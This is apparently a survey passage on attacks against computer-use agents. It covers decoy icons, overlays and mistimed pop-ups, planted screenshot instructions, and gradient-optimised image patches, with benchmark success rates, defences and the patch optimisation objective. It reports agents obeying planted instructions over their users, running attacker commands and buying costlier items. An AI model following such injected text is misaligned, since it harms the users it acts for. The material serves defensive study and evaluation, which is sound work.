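The test used 885 screenshots, and the researchers excluded any that a model got wrong before they added icons. The attacker needed only black-box access. The table gives the results for icons developed against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate interfaces.

| Model attacked | Missed the target, random icons | Missed the target, chosen icons | Clicked a planted icon |
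|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

Icons developed against GUI-Owl-7B worked almost equally well on all three, so an attacker can prepare them on an open model and use them against a closed one. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The miss rate for general-purpose Qwen3-VL models fell from about 38% at 2 billion parameters to 25% at 32 billion, but OpenCUA, which is specialized for operating computers, did slightly worse at 32 billion than at 7 billion.

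The last column matters most to an attacker, because a click on a planted icon does whatever the attacker has set it to do, while a click that only misses the target may land on empty space. In all three columns, an attack counts as a success if any of up to 15 altered screenshots worked. After only the first of three rounds, Claude's miss rate was 7.0%. An attacker who can post a single page and never sees the agent's clicks should expect a rate closer to that, or lower. The researchers also pasted icons directly into screenshots, whereas a user posting a comment or a product listing can rarely place a graphic right beside the site's own buttons.

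### Counterfeit buttons and overlays on phones

An app on the same phone can put graphics almost anywhere on the screen. In a May 2025 study, Wu and colleagues assumed that the user had installed a harmless-looking app and allowed it to draw over other apps. They tested five research agents, all running on the older GPT-4o, and four unnamed commercial agents. The table shows successful attacks out of ten. Agent D has two figures because it can read the screen from either a screenshot or the view tree.

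| Attack | Five research agents | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D (screenshot, view tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake button near the real one | 4 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 0 |
| Extra layer in the view tree | 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2, 9 |
| Transparent window over the button | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10, 10 |
| Pop-up just before the tap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0 |

How an agent read the screen largely determined which attacks worked. Two research agents using only screenshots were unaffected by changes to the view tree, but they tapped the fake button in seven and nine of the ten trials. Agent D showed the same trade-off when it switched modes. Changing the view tree mostly made agents stop or loop, which disrupts the task but doesn't give the attacker control.

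The transparent window worked even though the agent read the screen correctly. The agent chose the real Send button and tapped the correct point, but the window received the tap, so better vision would not have helped.

The researchers then changed one of the agents, Mobile-Agent-v2, so that it matched each action to both the view tree and the screen, and checked the screen again before tapping. Fake buttons then succeeded in two of ten trials, down from nine, and transparent windows and pop-ups no longer worked. Ten trials is a small sample, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to satisfy both, but it makes sense to compare two sources that fail in different ways.

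### The visual confused deputy

David C's "confusable deputy" was a model that obeys injected instructions. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, March 2026) applies the same idea to an agent that follows its user's instructions but presses the wrong object. If the model means to press $e_{\text{perceived}}$ and its coordinates fall on $e_{\text{actual}}$, a visual confused deputy event occurs when

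$$e_{\text{actual}} \neq e_{\text{perceived}}$$

The cause may be an ordinary grounding error, a doctored screenshot or a screen that changed before the click.

The team demonstrated a doctored screenshot on a mock security dashboard. The attacker had compromised the software that runs the agent, a much stronger position than being able to write on a web page. Before passing the screenshot on, that software swapped the pictures of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", so a model trying to acknowledge an alert would press the reset button. The demonstration used a script in place of a model. The script clicked where a model would have clicked, and the reset dialog opened. This confirms what the click does, but doesn't measure how often a model would click the wrong button. The swapped buttons looked genuine, so a model would have had no visible sign that anything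 was wrong.

The researchers argue that such an attack would pass for a normal mistake, citing an earlier benchmark in which agents missed their targets 56.7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra misses less often, so a wrong click is more likely to attract attention. An investigator could still struggle to explain it, because the agent's log would contain the doctored screenshot and a click that matched it. Only a separate screenshot taken directly from the display would reveal the swap.

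The proposed defence checks each click from outside the agent before it happens. It crops the area around the target and compares it with two sets of reference images, one of permitted buttons and one of restricted ones. It also compares the model's stated reasoning with two similar sets of text. If either comparison indicates danger, it blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

The picture and text comparisons catch different problems. In the button swap, the model's reasoning showed nothing wrong, and only the picture of the target revealed the attack. In a test of 20 cases with plain buttons such as "Send", the text comparison caught every dangerous click and the picture comparison caught none. On 260 screenshots of real professional software, with simulated mistakes, the best combination blocked 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. At that rate, it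 would wrongly block three or four clicks in a 30-click task.

A separate test of 13 desktop scenarios overstates how well the check works. It blocked all seven harmful actions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one was a real mismatch between intention and target. It blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, and it blocked two legitimate actions, sending an email and emptying the bin, for the same reason. The check doesn't read text that the agent types, and it judges each click separately. The team did not test it against attempts to fool the classifier. To catch a swapped button, the check must also take its own screenshot, since the agent's doctored copy would show the harmless button.

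### Screens that change before the click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, a study of mistimed clicks, measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks in April 2026. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The attacker in the study could run ordinary programs in the same desktop session but could not alter the agent, its instructions or its connection to the model.

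Each of the three attacks began one second after the screenshot. The first covered the whole screen with a fake warning, the second raised a hidden window over a shop's "Place Order" button, and the third activated an invisible page layer that sent the order form to the attacker. The table shows how often each model's click reached the attacker's element in 45 trials of each attack.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
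|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen warning | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible layer on the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The attacker had placed the window where Claude usually clicked, and Qwen clicked a few pixels lower, just outside it, so Qwen's zero doesn't show that it was more careful. A larger window would probably have captured both models' clicks. Small banners in the corner and ordinary dialog boxes never captured Claude's click.

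The study's defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if a 160-pixel square around the target differs too much between the two, if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably, or if a new window has appeared with a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title. The defence adds less than a tenth of a second.

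In 180 trials with Claude, the check stopped every full-screen warning, banner, dialog box and raised window. The comparisons had to be combined because the raised window changed only the area around the target and was already on the list of open windows, while the corner banner left the target untouched. The check raised no false alarms in 30 normal trials, but these ran on a quiet desktop. A video advert or loading animation could easily change more than 0.2% of the screen, and an agent that cancelled every time might never finish on a busy page. Raising the 0.2% limit would let small changes through.

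With the invisible layer, the check raised an alarm in only one of 45 trials, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. The two screenshots were otherwise identical, so no pixel comparison could have found the attack. An overlay already in place when the agent takes its first screenshot would also escape detection, since nothing changes between the two. The study suggests also comparing the page's DOM before and after the delay, which should reveal a new layer. This would require a reliable copy of the DOM, which a malicious browser extension, one of the study's examples of an attacker, might be able to tamper with.

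## Instructions planted in screenshots

A plain sentence in an email, product listing, advert or pop-up may be enough to misdirect a computer-use agent, if the agent takes a screenshot of it and treats it as the next step in its task. The attacker doesn't need hidden pixels, decoy icons or a well-timed window. A person would usually notice such text, but a user who has handed the task over may not be looking at the screen.

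### Why agents follow text on a page

Agents have to follow some of the instructions they see. On a supplier's site, for example, a bookkeeper's agent may have to follow prompts to accept cookies and type in an invoice number before it can reach the invoice. The bookkeeper didn't ask for either step, so the model has to infer that they serve the request.

A planted instruction exploits the model's need to infer its next step from what is on the screen. Suppose a line above an Approve button tells customers to re-enter their bank details on a linked form first. The line appears in the same screenshot as the total and suggests a specific action just as the model is choosing one. The model has to judge whether the step is part of its task, and the attacker tries to word the instruction so that it appears to be.

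A planted instruction can be much more effective when it fits the user's task. *VPI-Bench* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with the same kind of malicious email under two requests. The model started on the attacker's goal in 96.67% of trials when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that is already sending messages has less reason to find one more message odd. It also has more opportunity to send one, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of plausibility.

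An instruction's place in the workflow can also make it look routine. When a pop-up covers a shop's page, complying with it looks like a step needed to reach the page. TRAP, a December 2025 benchmark of persuasion against web agents, found that buttons worked up to 3.5 times as well as hyperlinks. Whether the instruction appears early or late in the task seems to have a less consistent effect. When *VPI-Bench* moved the malicious message from the start of an inbox or chat to the end, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more vulnerable and Sonnet 3.7 became less vulnerable.

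Apparent authority is harder to assess. Attackers often present an instruction as a system notice, a compliance check or a request from a manager, but this may backfire because developers train models to reject text that looks like an attack. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested worked by copying a style the model already treated as trustworthy.

Fine-print injection puts the instruction in text that people routinely skip, such as a privacy policy or terms of sale. An agent that takes a legible screenshot of the passage has all of it in its context, including the instruction that a person scrolling past would miss.

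### Pop-ups and VPI-Bench

In 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang ran an early test of pop-up attacks on agents that are now obsolete. The agents clicked the pop-ups in 86% of cases, and their success rate on the user's own tasks fell by 47%. The attacker needed privileged knowledge to reach the highest click rates, and the study did not track what happened after a click.

*VPI-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents attempt the attacker's goal and whether they complete it. Its 306 test pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where the instruction appears in a pop-up, and Messenger and an email service, where it appears in a message. A typical instruction tells the agent to find a file containing bank details on the user's computer and copy them into a form. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor which agent will read the page. Three language models vote on whether the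 agent attempted and completed the goal, and they agreed with human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion.

The researchers tested computer-use agents, which could open files and run programs, and browser-use agents, which worked only on websites. The table gives the share of cases in which each agent completed the attacker's goal, averaged over three runs.

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
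|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

The benchmark's headline figures, up to 51% for computer use and up to 100% for browser use, are the highest results in each group and rest on few cases. Messenger supplied only 23 of the 306 pages, and the reported percentages are consistent with 13 pages for computer-use agents and 10 for browser-use agents. The 100% on Amazon is consistent with 19 pages, each run three times.

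Sonnet 3.7 followed the planted instruction in every Amazon pop-up when it ran as a browser-use agent, and in under a third of them when it ran as a computer-use agent. The two agents faced different test cases, and Anthropic's computer-use software added its own protection against injection. The browser-use agent could also read the instruction in the page's HTML, whereas the computer-use agent relied on screenshots. The 100% rate for the browser-use agent therefore doesn't measure how persuasive an instruction is when a model sees it only in a screenshot.

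The computer-use agents recognised attacks most often when the instruction looked out of place. On the BBC pages, where the user wanted a news summary and a request to send someone a file is strange, Sonnet 3.5 identified the pop-up as an attack about two-thirds of the time. On Email, where such a request is ordinary, both Sonnet models recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks.

### Attempts and completed attacks

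RedTeamCUA, another 2025 benchmark, tests agents that move between websites and a desktop operating system. Agents tried to follow the planted instructions in as many as 92.5% of cases, and attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time in end-to-end settings. The success rate was 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, more recently, 60% against Sonnet 4.5.

The gap between starting an attacker's task and completing it was even wider in WASP, a 2025 test of web agents. Its best-known figure, 58.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, is the rate at which agents took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. Only 0–17% of attacks, depending on the model, reached the goal. Quoting the 58.3% as a success rate therefore overstates the harm in that test.

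### Hand-written attacks on newer models

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether the techniques behind these results still worked. Most of the original attack wording was unpublished, so Saban wrote 56 templates by hand, based on descriptions in earlier papers. The templates included pop-ups, fake policy notices and altered form labels. Across 793 runs, agents filled in leave requests, answered emails, shopped and used a mock bank.

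The best-known result is zero successes in 140 multi-step runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a 95% upper limit of 2.60% on the success rate. The larger figure of 793 runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 564 of them were single-step tests on the older Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Adding up the separate experiments suggests that four of the 140 runs contained no attack, though removing them barely changes the upper limit.

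Saban also excluded one task, in which the agent had to read a bank balance, because the reference answer was out of date and the scoring software marked correct answers as wrong. But the excluded runs contained the only two successful attacks on the newer models. In each, a banner said that the task was already complete, and the agent stopped without giving a balance. The outdated reference answer doesn't explain why the agents stopped. Including the task gives two successful attacks in 158 runs, or 1.27%, with an upper limit of 4.49%.

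Notices claiming that the job was done also accounted for nearly all the successful attacks on the older models. They stopped Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in 36.7% of the runs that used them, compared with an overall attack success rate of 6–7%. These notices combine an instruction to stop with false evidence about the state of the task, so an agent could ignore the instruction and still stop because it treated the false claim as true.

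Sonnet 4.6 resisted under all four system prompts Saban tried, including one that told it to follow any notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training. But the agents in these tests read the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, and Saban describes the templates as text attacks. The 140 runs therefore provide little evidence about instructions that exist only as pixels.

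Saban tested visual attacks separately by running 50 *VPI-Bench* cases on the same two models. On the pop-up sites, the agent began pursuing the attacker's goal in one of 30 runs. With malicious emails and chat messages, it did so in five of 20. Neither model entered any credentials, and most attempts ended at a real Google login page that the agent couldn't get past. An attacker could avoid that obstacle by hosting a form that needs no login.

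Saban compares these results with "51–100%" for the older Sonnet models, which combines the two maximum success rates in *VPI-Bench* and is not the range across its platforms. Sonnet 3.7's attempt rates as a computer-use agent are a closer comparison. They were 19–59% on the three pop-up sites, so one in 30 is a large improvement. For emails and messages, they were 38.5% and 59.0%. Five out of 20 is lower, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

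### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from the age of the models. Saban examined six earlier papers and found that old models and unpublished attack wording made most of their headline results impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.5, the model in WASP's headline result, before Saban could test it. According to Saban, four of the six papers combined a retired model with unpublished wording. That count seems high, because Saban's table lists only WASP's target as fully withdrawn and several others as partly available.

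Abstracts also tend to feature the most vulnerable model. RL-Hammer trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they work. Its attack success rate was 98% on GPT-4o but 26% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. TRAP's average success rate was 25%, with 43% on DeepSeek-R1 and 13% on GPT-5.

Saban attributes most of the remaining gap to wording. A system like RL-Hammer can produce phrases that no person would write and that safety training has never covered, while a hand-written template resembles the attacks that developers train against. This is plausible, but Saban's test of it was weak. An automated attacker added random text to five of the templates, had five tries at each combination of task and template, and failed in all 100 runs. By comparison, the Repeat-After-Me attack, which succeeded with images in the user's message, allowed up to 1,600 queries.

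Anthropic's tests offer better evidence that the attacker's strength matters. The company evaluates its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that tries many known techniques and combines them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's results, reports a 55.41% attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 in browser use without safeguards. The same model resisted all of Saban's hand-written browser attacks, apart from the excluded bank task. The two tests used different pages and scoring, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

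A model can also resist one kind of attack and consistently fail against another. Saban gave Sonnet 4.6 malicious skill files, documents that teach a coding agent how to do a job. One hand-written file succeeded in all 40 runs. The average success rate across three files was 33.3% (40 of 120 runs), so the other two never succeeded. Against GPT-5.4, the average was 66.8% across six files.

Saban takes this as evidence that developers have hardened models mainly for browsing. But an agent loads a skill file to follow it, so the file starts with more authority than a web page. The different results for the three files also show how much an attack's success can depend on its wording. Saban tried most of the browser templates only one to three times on each task and model, so zero successes with those templates can't rule out a hand-written one that works reliably.

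### Results from developers' own tests

Developers publish injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from *Prompt Injection Robustness* and cover three Claude models from early 2026. The computer-use column shows success after one attempt, and the range covers runs with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
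|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.39–0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

Saban cites a much lower browser figure for Sonnet 4.6, 1.29%, from an earlier Anthropic card, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. The later test probably used stronger attacks, so a developer can't conclude from the two Sonnet 4.6 figures that the model got worse. A low rate in one card also doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

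VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. Saban found the reverse pattern with Sonnet 4.6, which resisted web pages but followed instructions in a malicious coding file. Neither result supports a general ranking of coding and computer use by risk, because the attacks, models and permissions were all different.

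Later models seem much harder to hijack. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a general injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, versus 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. If that benchmark is the same Gray Swan test, unchanged, the attackers' success rate against Mythos 5.1 should be below 2.0%.

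These results show rapid progress, but the Gray Swan test covers injection in general, so its results don't show how often a model follows instructions in a screenshot. Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, and the rates above don't apply to either.

### Repeated exposure

A small chance of failure adds up when an agent meets many attacks. If each exposure has probability $p$ of success and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ exposures is

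$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. An agent that resists 99% of injections therefore has about a 63% chance of obeying at least one of 100. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but over 1,000 exposures it is again about 63%.

A small test can provide little reassurance. Saban's zero successful attacks in 140 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.60%. At that rate, an agent would have about a 93% chance of obeying at least one of 100 independent attacks.

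Real injection attempts often aren't independent. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, a 17.8% success rate on the first attempt would have risen to a cumulative 79% by the eighth. VentureBeat reported that it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6% without safeguards, and that the rate with safeguards was 57.1%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

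To see why this matters, suppose that one page in 100 always hijacks the agent and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. If the agent picks one page at random and opens it 100 times, its risk is still 1%, because the repeated visits add nothing. If it picks a page at random each time, its risk is 63%. In general, if $p$ varies between cases but the agent faces the same case each time,

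$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \le 1 - \left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over cases. The simple formula then overestimates the risk.

This estimate can also be too low. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can improve the next one, so $p$ can rise with each try. An instruction in one screenshot stays in the context and may support a second instruction several pages later. Many users also run the same model, so wording that works on one agent may work on thousands of others the same day, even if the average risk per user is low.

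### Injections on the live web

Most pages contain no attack, so the number of pages an agent visits is much larger than the $n$ in these calculations. Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or about one in 78,000. An agent that opened 1,000 of those URLs at random every day would encounter an injection about every 11 weeks.

Attackers can plant instructions where the agents they are targeting are likely to look. They can reach shopping agents by posting on a shopping site, or a particular bookkeeper's agent by sending it an invoice. Email and chat are especially exposed because the attacker can choose the recipient, and the newer models also did worst on them in Saban's small visual test.

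A count of injections on web pages is also a poor guide to how often attackers use images. Searching a page's source for suspicious sentences takes fairly little computation, but it misses any words that exist only inside a picture. The Comet, InkJect and GhostCommit attacks used images, but all three were researchers' demonstrations, not attacks found in use. To find similar attacks on the live web, a crawler would have to download the pictures on each page and read the text in them.

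## Image patches optimised against the model

An image can steer a model even if it contains no words at full size or after shrinking. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate many small changes to a picture's pixels that together make a chosen output more likely. Researchers call these changes an adversarial perturbation. When the altered image fills only part of the screen, they often call it a patch.

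### How an attacker finds the changes

A vision-language model uses ordinary arithmetic to turn pixel values into probabilities for the next token. Software can therefore calculate how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of a given output. The full list of these effects is the gradient. To make a chosen output more likely, an attacker uses the gradient to adjust every value slightly, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Developers train models with the same calculation, but they adjust the model instead of the image.

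For an image $x$, a user's prompt $q$ and a target text $y^*$ of $K$ tokens, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\left(y^*_k \mid y^*_{<k},\, x+\delta,\, q\right)$$

The sum is small when the model is likely to write each token of the target text in turn. The condition under "min" limits how much any single colour value can change. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so a limit of 4/255, or 1.6% of the full range, lets a value of 120 become anything from 116 to 124. Many studies allow 16/255, or 6.3%.

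Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values. If changing any one of them by one level shifts the log-odds of the target output by 0.00001, then changing each by four levels, in whichever direction favours the target, shifts the log-odds by about 6 and multiplies the odds by roughly 400. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the log-odds by less than 0.02. Real models aren't this simple, but the example shows why random noise of the same strength usually does nothing.

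### Changing what the model sees

An attacker can aim for the model's internal representation of a different picture instead of a particular sentence. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) adjusted a source picture, such as one of a dog, until the model's representation of each region resembled that of the same region in a target picture, such as one of a cat. They counted the replacement as complete only if the model named the cat as the main object, reported that there was a cat and reported that there was no dog. The table gives their September results for Qwen3-VL, an open model, on 469 pairs of images.

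| Limit on each value | Complete replacement | Model says the target is present |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% |

Optimising for a fixed answer did worse, levelling off at about 24% from 4/255 upwards, because an image tuned to one question often failed on the others. Many incomplete replacements were still misleading because the model blended the two pictures into one plausible scene. On video, a limit of 1/255 was enough for complete replacement in 35.9% of cases.

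Earlier attacks of this kind had achieved little at 4/255, which made models look robust to such small changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that those attacks used much of the permitted perturbation to work across models or survive compression. Their own attack does neither. It is white-box, and the perturbed image reaches the model at the resolution the attacker planned for. A single language model judged every answer, with no check against human judgement. The 38.2% therefore measures the model's sensitivity, and an attacker posting a picture on a web page should expect a lower figure.

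### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

The attack above produces false evidence. Making a model write an attacker's chosen words is a different task, and in *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured how much the two can differ. They tried to plant seven phrases, including a web address and a request for the user's card number, using perturbations of up to 16/255. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models, with one answer in each pair to a clean picture and the other to its perturbed version.

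| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer changed markedly | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Any content related to the target phrase | 50 | 0.76% |
| The phrase itself or a close equivalent | 19 | 0.29% |
| The phrase verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.03% |

The 66.4% combines one model, BLIP-2, whose answers stayed the same in all 2,205 of its pairs, with three others whose answers changed almost every time. Counting any changed answer as a success would have made the attack look powerful, even though the attacker almost never got the chosen phrase.

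In most of the few successes, what the attack added to the answer resembled something already in the picture. One model included the attacker's web address when asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code. Another described account and bank details that weren't on the shipping bill it was shown. The phrase telling the model to ignore its previous instructions had no visible effect on any answer.

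An attacker who optimises the final image directly against the target can far exceed these rates in producing text. Liu and Lao instead optimised an abstract image, then used a general-purpose program to convert it into faint noise that they could add to any photograph. They believe the conversion lost much of the specific wording.

### From generated text to a changed computer

A patch on a web page goes through the same rendering and resizing as the images in resizing attacks, and it must also work despite cropping, compression and the other content in the screenshot. If the model then writes the attacker's text, that text must still be accepted by the agent's action parser, which turns the model's reply into clicks and keystrokes.

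*AgentHijack*, from September 2026, measured the losses along this chain. The researchers put a 700 by 500 pixel patch on two kinds of test page and gave agents harmless tasks that led them to those pages. The attacker's goal was to make the agent run a terminal command, such as one that copies a private key, deletes a folder or stops a VPN service. The researchers tested five open models on 120 cases each, with a patch optimised against the model being tested. The optimisation could change each pixel value by at most about 32 levels.

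| Model | Wrote the target text | Parser accepted the action | Computer's state changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the attacker's text every time but never did any damage. Its live runs tended to end in wrong clicks or repeated actions. Aguvis often wrote malformed commands, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting. More than half of the 122 successful attacks came from Qwen3.5-4B alone, so the 20.3% success rate is a poor estimate for any particular agent. In some of the successful cases, the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to the user's task.

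The first column comes from offline tests on screenshots and the other two from live runs, so part of the drop reflects the move to a real browser. In a separate test of position, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its intended place on the page and in none of 96 trials at eight other places. The user's tasks made the attack easier because they all required the agent to open a terminal anyway.

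### Planning for the whole chain

An attacker can design a patch with these later steps in mind. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that choose from a numbered list of items on a page. A seller's photograph may be item 3 on one visit and item 7 on the next, so a perturbation that always produces "click 3" will often select somebody else's product. They rebuilt each page many times with the photograph in different places, and optimised the perturbation for whichever label the photograph had in each version. They also traced the agent's code to find the parts of the reply that determine the action, which cut the text they had to control by 87.4% on average.

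The attack's average success rate across four agent set-ups was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method, counting only actions the browser carried out. In full runs, one of the agents chose the attacker's item and finished the purchase, booking or other selection 86.9% of the time. The losses in *AgentHijack* therefore do not reliably protect against an attacker who knows the agent's software.

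The two results aren't directly comparable, because the shopping agents were already about to click on an item and the attacker only had to change which one. Han and colleagues also had the model's weights and the agent's code, and tested older open models. The 91.9% covers new user requests, but on page versions the researchers had used during optimisation. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes patches that worked across different user requests and screen configurations, which suggests that patches need not be as sensitive to their surroundings as those in *AgentHijack*.

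Attack success depends heavily on the set-up. In an older web-agent study, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) perturbed one product image covering less than 5% of a page's pixels and hijacked agents running closed models such as GPT-4o in up to 67% of cases. Their gradient method needed a component with known parameters, such as an open-weight captioning model that described images for the main model. When Han and colleagues adapted the attack to their own agents and counted only executed clicks, it succeeded 9–16% of the time.

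### Transfer to closed models

An attacker who can't inspect a model can't compute its gradient, so they usually optimise an image against several open models and hope that it also fools the closed one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Causing some error is fairly easy because many changes to an image will do it. Causing a chosen error takes a much more specific change, which may differ between models with different vision encoders, training and resizing.

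In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) optimised images against five open models while varying brightness and colour, so that the perturbation relied less on the quirks of any one model. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five commercial models. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 55.7–61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, averaging 66.7%. Compressing the images as JPEGs reduced success only from 85.5% to 80.3% on six slightly older commercial models.

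These figures measure how often a model's description of an altered image matched a description of the attacker's target picture, not whether the attacker could give the model commands. The attacker could alter the whole image by up to 16/255. Another model scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a stricter threshold of 0.9, where its best attack succeeded only 3.3–15.0% of the time on closed models. The attacks and models differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

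Perturbed images can also remain effective after passing through a company's ordinary upload process. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a perturbed photograph of a pizza, uploaded through their normal browser interfaces, in terms of elephants. An agent relying on such a description would be using false evidence. There is weaker evidence that patches carrying instructions transfer to closed models. *MIRAGE* (2026), which hides injections in small regions of web pages, reports limited transfer to these models and attributes this to a trade-off between transfer and staying unnoticed.

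### Choosing the expensive product

A dishonest seller could use perturbed images that transfer between models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, April 2026) tested whether a perturbed product photograph could make an agent buy an expensive item when the user had asked for a cheap one, even with the unaltered price on the screen. The perturbation, limited to 8/255, raised the probability of a click on the expensive item and pushed the model's representation of the photograph towards the average for 500 cheap products. Attacks that optimised for only one of these effects succeeded less than 50% of the time.

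Across 200 scenarios, two phone agents running open models chose the expensive item 82% and 79% of the time, up from 4% with clean photographs. The researchers then tested whether the attack also worked on three closed models from 2024.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible "Best Deal" text | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Visible pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Perturbation optimised on one open model | 13% | 11% | 9% |
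| Perturbation optimised on several open models | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In the transfer test, each model saw one screenshot and chose one point on it. It didn't have to open the product page, check the basket or pay, any of which might have revealed the higher price. The attacker also knew the page layout, which a real seller may not. The result shows that a perturbation can influence a single choice more effectively than a simple visible message, but the test didn't measure how often a model would complete the purchase.

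### Patches compared with readable text

| | Readable text | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A place to post words | Control of an image's pixels, plus the target model or similar open ones |
| Visibility to people | Legible unless tiny or faint | No words to read, though the noise may be visible |
| Transfer | The same wording can work on several models | Changed descriptions and single choices transfer better than commands |
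| Evidence of real use | Thousands of text injections on live web pages | Researchers' tests only |

The studies mostly rely on a perturbation's numerical size to infer that people won't notice it. Liu and Lao's images score about 25.2 decibels on the similarity scale that Quiring and colleagues used for resizing attacks, where 25 counted as a strong match. The patches in *AgentHijack* could change each pixel value twice as much as Liu and Lao's perturbations could.

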